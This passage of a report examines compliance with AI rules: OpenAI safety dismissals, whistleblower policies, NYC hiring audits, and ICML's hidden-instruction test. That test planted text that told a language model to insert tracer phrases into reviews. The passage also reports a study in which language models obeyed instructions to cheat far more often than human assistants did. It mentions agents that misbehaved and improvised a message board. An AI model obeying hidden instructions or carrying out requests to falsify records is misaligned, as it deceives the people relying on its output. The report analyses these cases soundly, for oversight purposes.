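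A safety culture consists of shared habits that lead people to take care when no rule or supervisor forces them to. Robinson thinks that rules cannot replace it. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. He writes, in passages quoted by Zvi, that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who, as far as he knows, had experience of making aircraft or reactors safe. A forecaster can compare that claim with the company's later hiring.

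OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, publicly called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". His statement suggests that at least some staff could criticise the company openly, but it doesn't show whether managers acted on such criticism.

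### The dismissals at OpenAI

That same month, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had pressed the company to keep models' written reasoning readable to people, which helps monitors catch misbehaviour. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They denied that the company dismisses anyone for raising concerns and said it forgives good-faith mistakes.

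Korbak's account differs. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning about losing the ability to monitor models.

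Balesni had been working with other companies on a joint commitment to keep models' reasoning visible. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher he sent a proposal to.

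The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its Astra model and suspected Greenblatt of passing it on, which he denies. Security staff asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some had set messages with him to disappear. The company said it had not approved the messaging app, Signal, but using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Wang said she was told she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier and had opened one sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

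Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while pursuing a genuine safety concern, and a company can enforce the rule more strictly against people whose concerns it finds inconvenient. Outsiders have not seen the investigation's evidence, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI would have treated an uncritical employee the same way.

The dismissals can discourage other staff whichever account is true. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones (CNBC, 2026). He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible because OpenAI has not published what the three did wrong, so colleagues cannot be sure what to avoid. In the volunteer's dilemma with ten witnesses, if the personal loss from reporting doubles from 20% to 40% of the benefit, the chance that nobody reports rises from 17% to 36%.

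Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would reduce that fear while protecting secrets. Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR unless it fell into a listed category, such as model architectures.

### Reporting channels and legal protection

OpenAI now lets any employee flag a suspected incident involving a model's behaviour, and its safety and alignment teams review the report. According to Asianet Newsable, citing Axios, OpenAI publishes an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer.

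These deadlines could have helped in May 2026, when one team saw the agents' improvised message board. Under either of the faster tracks, a report would have become public well before the July attack. But OpenAI decides which track applies, and the most serious cases are likely to go to the track without a fixed deadline. The process also covers only misbehaving models, so an employee who thinks a manager has ignored a safety rule needs a different channel.

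For its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute rated companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. It used public documents and companies' survey answers, and gave an item zero if it found no information. The table shows the average scores for the five highest-rated companies.

| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
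| Channels and who may use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full policy. OpenAI earned full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days and Anthropic earned none, but of the two, only Anthropic offered anonymous two-way contact with investigators. OpenAI also scored zero for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, where Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored 10. These scores predate OpenAI's dispute with its researchers over contact with such bodies.

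No company scored any points for checking for retaliation after an investigation ends. A company with a good policy can also have a bad record. Reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir and faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

Asking staff whether they trust these channels would be more informative than reading the policies. The institute suggests that at least 70% of employees should agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It cites no such survey in its notes on the nine companies' records, so outsiders have to judge trust from individual cases, which mostly become public when something has gone wrong.

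State law also gives whistleblowers some protection. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 bar large developers from retaliating against covered employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

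California's law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude someone like Coxon who trains models. It covers reports to government and to certain people inside the company, but not to nonprofit evaluators or journalists. A general warning that models are becoming harder to monitor might not count as a report of a specific danger. Other employment laws may help in such cases, but an employee would have to risk her job before a court decided.

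### Codes, oaths and rewards

A code of ethics is an easy way to try to influence staff. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested one in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that called for a decision, such as whether to report a problem to a customer. Telling participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, had no detectable effect on their answers.

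Reading a code may be too weak a prompt. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) asked 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play a tax game for money and compared 21 honesty oaths. Ten of them significantly improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. An AI company could similarly ask the person responsible for a test to sign a statement that the report is complete. But the experiment tested people in only one short game, and signing may lose its effect once it becomes routine.

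Neither method gives staff the power to stop anything. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 people about their ethical concerns. Job insecurity and the employer's incentives often kept them from resolving a problem they had already recognised. Better protection or more authority would probably help people in that position more than another code of ethics.

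Rewards can make outside reporting worth the risk. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the main securities regulator (7%). Among employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had lost important responsibilities.

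In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers attribute much of the gap to the False Claims Act, which lets people who expose fraud against the US government keep a share of the money it recovers. Health-care companies often bill the government, so their staff are more likely to qualify for this reward. The sample contains only discovered frauds, and the industries differ in other ways, so the gap may overstate the reward's effect.

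SB 53 does not give whistleblowers a share of the penalty. Even 30% of its maximum penalty of $1 million would be only $300,000, and many AI researchers could lose that much in unvested shares alone. The False Claims Act might apply if a developer won a federal contract by lying about its safety tests, but it would not cover promises made only to the public.

### Reading dissent as evidence

*California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the attorney general blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. Robinson's resignation appears to support his claim. But an open dispute can also be a sign that safety norms still exist, because people resign in protest only if they care about safety and expect their employer to care too.

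Two companies can have the same number of protest resignations even if far more employees care about safety at one than at the other. Suppose each has 1,000 employees. At the first, 300 feel strongly about safety and 1% of them resign in protest. At the second, 30 do and 10% of them resign. Both lose three people, but the first still has 297 employees who might object to a breach, while the second has 27. A company where nobody cares about safety would have no protest resignations. The Future of Life Institute found no reported whistleblower or retaliation cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its reviewers disagreed about whether that deserved any credit.

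What staff complain about is more useful to a forecaster than how many complain. Robinson described practices he had worked with for years, so his account should lower the estimate of how carefully OpenAI carries out its commitments. Coxon's account should mainly raise the estimate of future competitive pressure. The dismissals are harder to interpret, but until OpenAI shows otherwise, they should lower the estimated chance that its staff will report problems to outsiders.

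A forecaster could learn more from what happened before and after each dispute. If the person raised the problem internally and a manager changed the plan, the norms were working, even if the person later left over something else. If several people raised it and nobody replied, the norms were failing. It also matters whether a departing safety lead's successor gets the same authority, and whether people who objected in the past still work there and get promoted.

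For OpenAI, the most informative evidence would be a comparison between the number of reports staff make through the new process in the months after the dismissals and the number of incidents monitors find on their own. If staff reports fall while monitors keep finding as many incidents as before, employees have probably become afraid to report them. An independent review of the three dismissals would also help, especially if the reviewer could see how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules.

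## Whether users and deployers follow the rules

A developer's models can cause harm even if the developer keeps every promise about its own conduct, because much of what happens after release depends on users and deployers. They have four main duties.

| Duty | Example | What complying costs | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying within the provider's usage policy | Not using a chatbot to write fraudulent emails | The gain from the forbidden use | The provider, whose filters can scan conversations |
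| Following an employer's rules on AI | Keeping customers' records out of public chatbots | A slower way of working | The employer, if the work happens on its systems |
| Disclosing AI use | Telling a journal that a chatbot drafted part of a paper | A sentence, and perhaps some credit | Usually nobody |
| Supervising an AI system | Reading an agent's request before approving it | Time and attention, many times a day | Usually nobody, until something goes wrong |

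Most people don't want to commit fraud, so they lose nothing by following a usage policy. Forecasters mainly need to predict the behavior of the small minority who would gain a lot by breaking it. Some providers publish how many accounts they ban, but these figures are as ambiguous as the incident counts described earlier.

The other three duties require a little effort from nearly everyone, repeatedly. Suppose that checking an AI-written report takes ten minutes, worth $10 of an employee's time. If there is a 1% chance that someone notices a skipped check, and the employee would then lose $500, the expected penalty is $5. She will do the check only if her sense of duty and her beliefs about what colleagues do make up the other $5. Many people care that much about doing their job properly, but on a busy afternoon their time could become valuable enough that they would skip the check. Cutting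 the check to five minutes would close the $5 gap, as would doubling the chance of detection.

### Hiring algorithms in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Each employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for racial and gender bias, and must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

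This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies could buy identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them and don't have to report their decision. An employer that has published nothing may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have done the audit and kept it private. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer broke the law or was exempt.

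The range of possible compliance rates is enormous, as the table shows.

| Share of the 391 employers that the law covers | Employers covered | Compliance rate if 18 of them published an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 391 | 5% |
| 50% | 196 | 9% |
| 10% | 39 | 46% |
| 4.6% | 18 | 100% |

Surveys suggest that AI tools are common in hiring, so 100% compliance is hard to believe, but nobody knows how many of those tools meet the city's narrow definition.

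Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a full year, while an audit that revealed bias could expose an employer to a discrimination case costing far more. US regulators usually become suspicious when a tool selects a disadvantaged group at less than 80% of the rate of the most selected group, and nearly all the published audits reported results above that threshold. Employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them or decided that the law did not apply.

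More audits have appeared since. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months, and Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 by November 2024. That is still very few for a city of New York's size, though these counts are hard to interpret for the same reason.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, in the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all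 32 companies had already published an audit, so the review provides little evidence about employers that published nothing. It suggests that some companies that looked compliant had followed only the letter of the law, since the potential problems included the auditor's independence and the quality of the data.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Job applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, and those who do may struggle to report it. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

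The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any. It agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better routing of complaints. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. *Null Compliance* had said the department had no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

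Enforcement may be getting stronger. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner and that in September 2026 it announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. WilmerHale advises companies on enforcement risks, so it has some reason to emphasise them, but a forecaster should still expect employers to start rating their chance of being caught as higher.

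More enforcement would not settle which employers the law covers. Illinois has a broader rule, in force since January 2026, that requires employers to notify employees when they use AI for covered employment decisions. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a duty that applies when an employer uses AI for such a decision, even if the AI's output does not outweigh every other factor. New York could also require every large employer to file a signed statement saying whether it uses a hiring tool. Employers that did not file would then be in breach, and those that wanted to hide their use of a tool would have to lie, which people seem more reluctant to do than stay silent, even when nobody can check.

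### Employees and their employers' rules

University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, including over 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. TechInformed reports that 58% of the employees said they intentionally used AI at work, and nearly half admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive information to public chatbots. According to HRD's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work*, 57% had not been open about their use.

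These figures are self-reported, so the true ones could be higher if respondents were embarrassed, or lower if some misunderstood their employer's rules. The survey also predates the widespread use of AI agents at work.

Many of the lapses may have been unintentional. Only 40% of respondents said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and only 39% had received any AI training, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. Some people who admitted breaking a policy may therefore have been thinking of general rules on confidentiality. In The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Employees who don't know how often chatbots invent facts may see no reason to check the output.

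Ignorance is less likely to explain why people hide their AI use. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll ran four experiments with 4,439 people in total and found that observers judged workers who used AI to be lazier and less competent. Employees expected this judgement and were less willing to tell colleagues and managers that they used it. Disclosure is easy, but it can damage an employee's reputation, so an employer that wants honest reporting has to stop penalising it in appraisals.

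### Researchers who promise not to use AI

Scientific publishing has clearer rules on disclosure, but compliance is no better. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had adopted an AI policy, usually one requiring disclosure, yet signs of AI writing had grown just as much in those journals as in the rest. The study also searched the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI use.

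Not every paper in that group used AI, and some journals exempt minor language editing, so 99.9% is not the rate of non-compliance. The American Association for Cancer Research provided a better comparison by running a detector on manuscripts submitted to its journals. *Nature* reported in 2025 that 23% of abstracts submitted in 2024 probably contained AI-generated text, and that fewer than 25% of authors had disclosed their use although the publisher required disclosure. Detectors make mistakes, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

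ICLR, a machine-learning conference, now rejects papers whose authors made extensive use of a language model without disclosing it. In 2026, another leading conference, ICML, tested whether reviewers kept a stricter promise. One of its policies banned reviewers from using language models, and another allowed limited help. ICML applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. Each submitted paper contained instructions, invisible to a human reader, that told a language model to put two phrases into the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance.

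*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 795 reviews showed signs of language model use, although the 506 people who wrote them had agreed to the ban. Somebody checked each review by hand, and the estimated chance of wrongly flagging even one was 1 in 10,000. The organisers rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used a language model for more than half of their reviews.

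The 795 were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. If the ban covered half of all reviews, the rate among people who had promised not to use it would be about 2%. The true rate is probably higher, because the method mainly caught people who copied a chatbot's text with little change.

These reviewers had agreed to the rule and could have asked for the other policy. They also risked losing months of their own research, since ICML had warned that it might reject all the papers of a reviewer who failed in their duties. Some may have thought detection was almost impossible. If a reviewer valued the saved time at $200 and the risked paper at $20,000, she would gain by cheating only if she thought the chance of being caught was below 1%. Others may have forgotten which policy applied to them, and those who had said they would accept either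 policy may never have felt strongly about the ban. Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about anyone's intentions.

### Approving what an agent asks to do

Supervision is harder to verify than disclosure, because a person can approve an action without reviewing it. Lawmakers increasingly rely on supervision anyway. From July 2027, a California law will require a "human in the loop" for dismissals and disciplinary action, according to National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*.

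The most detailed usage data comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks for permission before it changes files or runs most commands. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests. Its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

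A high approval rate can be reasonable if nearly all requests are harmless. The interruption figures suggest that some experienced users had stopped checking each step and were watching the work as a whole instead. But users may interrupt because the agent has chosen a clumsy design, so interruptions don't show whether they would notice the agent deleting the wrong database. Anthropic's data includes how often people approve requests but doesn't measure how many dangerous requests they miss.

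A hypothetical example shows why users stop reading requests. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, one in 500 is dangerous, and a proper review takes 20 seconds. The user then spends 33 minutes a day on review and finds one dangerous request every five days on average. That may be worthwhile for the company, or for the customers whose data is at risk, but the user has to do nearly three hours of tedious work for each dangerous request found.

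Studies of other repetitive checks suggest that attention declines even among people who take the task seriously. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that they became 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder about a patient with each additional reminder in the same visit. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Dangerous requests are even rarer, at less than 1% of the requests a well-behaved agent makes.

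A better AI system can make the people overseeing it less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed its advice more automatically, and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. This matters for laws such as California's because a recruiter who trusts the software will satisfy a rule requiring a person to make the decision, but will add little protection.

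### Unwilling, tired or unskilled

A skipped check looks the same in the records whether the person was unwilling, exhausted or unable to recognise the problem. Penalties can motivate someone who knows what to do but can't be bothered. They do much less for someone exhausted from reading 80 requests, who needs fewer requests or shorter shifts, and they may encourage her to click faster to meet her other targets.

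People who lack skill need training or clearer information, but training can backfire too. *Navigating the jagged technological frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested business consultants on a problem chosen because AI would tend to get it wrong. Consultants without AI were right 84% of the time, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received a short introduction to using it. The introduction may have made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. Training for supervisors should therefore include practice on cases where the AI is wrong.

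Employers can find out why people miss errors. If people catch far more errors after a manager announces that she will check their work, they already had the ability but lacked a reason to use it. If they do well in the morning and badly by late afternoon, they are probably tired. If they miss the same errors when rested and paid for accuracy, they don't know what to look for.

### Delegation and cheating

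Handing a task to AI may also make people more willing to break a rule. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with 597 people who rolled a die ten times and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

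| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were almost identical in a second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate. About half chose to delegate, whichever method they were offered.

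People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without stating the lie. Köbis and colleagues think cheating this way feels less wrong, which fits earlier evidence that people use unclear facts to excuse selfish choices. But participants might also have taken a dial with a profit setting to mean that choosing profit was allowed. Changing the labels made little difference to the results, though the new labels still presented profit as a legitimate priority. The sums were also tiny, since an honest participant would earn 35 cents on average and a complete cheat 60.

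When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as users of chatbots do, about 25% asked for some cheating. In the die-rolling task, they did not ask for significantly more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant. In a tax-reporting task, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of income and humans 85.0%. So the experiments give little reason to think that people ask for more cheating simply because the assistant is a machine, and the way they give the instruction matters much more.

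The larger difference was between human and AI assistants. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they earned more by complying. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% of them in the die-rolling task and 60% in the tax task. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Explicitly forbidding the specific form of cheating reduced compliance the most, while general reminders about honesty reduced it less.

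Employees who refuse to falsify records help protect a company from its own managers, and replacing them with obedient agents removes that protection. But written instructions to an agent leave a record, which could make cheating easier to prove. WilmerHale reports that New York City's consumer department has also proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under the city's consumer protection laws by blaming technology they relied on. The rule would weaken the excuse that the dial in the experiment seems to have offered, because a manager who told an agent to maximise profit would be responsible for how it did so.

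### What raises compliance

There is good evidence from other fields that defaults influence what people choose. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies and found that people were considerably more likely to choose an option when it was preselected, although the size of the effect varied widely. An employer could give its agents no access to customer records unless someone deliberately grants it, so the records are protected even when nobody is paying attention. Köbis and colleagues suggest that tasks where people can gain by cheating should not be delegated by default. In their later experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, but nobody has tested whether this default reduces cheating at work.

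Reducing effort is the most direct remedy for fatigue. In 2025, Anthropic reported that letting Claude Code act freely within a restricted area of the computer cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. In the earlier example, the user would see 16 requests a day instead of 100 and could review them all in about five minutes. Anthropic did not report whether people read the remaining requests more carefully. Another approach is to make people think first, for example by having them make their own decision before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that its 199 participants relied less on wrong AI advice with such designs. Participants disliked the designs that helped most, so few people will probably use such a feature if their employer makes it optional.

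Evidence is mixed on whether telling people that most others comply makes them more likely to comply. Hallsworth and colleagues (2017) found that British taxpayers paid overdue tax sooner when a reminder letter told them that most people pay on time, but the German church members described earlier barely responded to similar information. An employer whose staff mostly hide their AI use cannot honestly tell them that most people disclose it, and announcing that half of them break the rules might encourage the rest to do the same. Such an employer could instead start by having respected managers say openly when they have used AI. Explaining the reasons for a rule may also help, since Feldman cites work by Eyal Zamir and colleagues showing that people comply more when they understand why a rule exists.

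Selective checks suit duties that millions of people perform many times a day, because nobody can inspect every case. They worked in the Danish tax experiment described earlier. ICML's hidden phrases show that an organiser can check thousands of people with little effort, but without a comparison group it is unclear how many reviewers the threat of rejection deterred. For employees, frequent checks with mild consequences would probably work better than rare dismissals, and would make them less afraid to admit a mistake.

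To test supervision, an employer can plant harmless requests that a careful person would reject. Airports similarly insert artificial images of weapons into baggage screeners' scans. The tests measure how many dangerous requests people miss, which approval rates cannot, and they make such requests less rare, which should help people notice the real ones. Staff should know that the tests exist and be told straight away what they missed. If someone rejects nine out of ten test requests before lunch but only five by the end of the day, the employer should give that person fewer requests to review before considering any penalty.

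## How well AI developers have kept their commitments

ICML's organisers could test whether reviewers kept a promise because they controlled the papers the reviewers read, but nobody outside an AI company has that kind of control over its safety work. Most evidence on whether developers keep their commitments therefore comes from scorecards, in which researchers compare what each company has published with a list of promises or good practices.

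### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored each of the 16 signatories on the 30 indicators they drew from the White House commitments, described earlier. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the full team settled their disagreements.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it signed a year after the first group and so had only five months to publish anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that signed that September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

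Scores also varied between commitments. The lowest average was 17%, for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. (One chart in the paper shows 23% because it includes full marks for the software company Palantir, which the text lists among the zeros.) The highest average was 92%, for marking AI-generated audio and images, but the researchers gave full marks to companies that don't make models that generate either. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

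The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or 24%. Two people guessing at random would have disagreed on about half. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as a promise to "protect children", which could mean many things. Because both scorers had the same documents, their disagreement roughly indicates how low v (the chance that informed people agree there was a breach) may be for such promises.

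### What the scores can and cannot show

Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have sound reasons not to disclose security details. But they point out that at least one company met each indicator on model-weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. This is a fair argument for more disclosure, but it isn't evidence that companies that disclose less have poor security.

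Some scores are probably too generous, because the researchers credited helpful steps without subtracting points for conduct that undermined those steps. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies sometimes judged themselves even more generously than the researchers did. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. A company's own announcement that it has fulfilled a commitment is therefore weak evidence that it has.

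A different method gave broadly similar results. A year after the first seven companies signed, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked each what it had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and marking AI content, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, public reporting and rewarding outside reports of flaws.

Neither inquiry can show what the companies would have done without the commitments. If eight of the 16 companies hired outside red-teamers, but seven would have done so anyway, the score would be 50% even though the promise changed only one company's behaviour. To measure that change, researchers would have to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, both before and after the signing. A government needs this comparison to decide whether to seek more voluntary promises, though a forecaster can predict whether a company will hire red-teamers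 without it.

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

- **Be precise.** Each commitment should have a specific goal and state what evidence would show that a company had met it.
- **Fit the company.** Several signatories barely develop models, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them. Governments should write commitments for a particular company or for a particular role in the supply chain.
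- **Let the public check.** Companies could, for instance, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did about each commitment and whether they changed anything because of it.

The last recommendation would help forecasters most, because they could then distinguish companies that do nothing from companies that act on their commitments without reporting it. Anthropic already has a web page listing what it has done on each of its commitments, though outsiders still have to trust its account.

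### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments include a promise that is much easier to check. Sixteen companies signed them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, the original signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, with thresholds for intolerable risk, before the next summit in France in early 2025.

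By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The eight that had not were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that two of these had published something related: IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out, but the other five companies without one were from elsewhere. Mistral and Z.ai still had not published one when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

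Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they had already done the main thing they promised there. Of the 17 companies without one, nine (53%) published one. Several did so in the days before the summit in France, which suggests that the deadline prompted them. This is better evidence that a promise changed behaviour than anything in the White House scores.

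The signatories promised to do more than publish a document. In February 2025, the Midas Project concluded that most of the original 16 signatories had not met every component of the promise, and it named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta had a framework by then and xAI had a draft. Stelling and colleagues later assessed 12 companies' frameworks and found a median score of 18%, so some of those companies may have kept the promise formally but not in substance.

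The most demanding promise companies made at Seoul was not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Four leading developers have since weakened their pledges to pause, so counting published frameworks overstates how well companies have kept their Seoul commitments. The frameworks also change often. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, including four after the rewrite of February 2026, so any judgment of whether Anthropic kept its promises has to specify the version.

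### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute checked nine companies and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral had signed, xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had declined. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had taken no public position.

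Adherence to the Code is harder to judge from outside, partly because signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and don't have to make everything public. Mistral might therefore satisfy the Code without publishing a framework, even though it promised to publish one at the Seoul summit.

The Code requires signatories to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on their severity. OpenAI told the institute in its survey response that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. This does not prove a breach, because OpenAI may have answered before it published its legal compliance framework in May 2026, and a company can report incidents without a written rule. But staff are more likely to miss a deadline of a few days if they have no written instructions on whom to notify.

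The AI Act did not allow the European Commission to fine these developers until August 2026, so their conduct before then is weak evidence of how they will behave now that they can be fined. Meta's refusal to sign the code also makes developers harder to compare. Meta cannot breach a code it didn't sign, so a count of breaches would make it look better than a signatory that fell slightly short.

### Grades for safety and transparency

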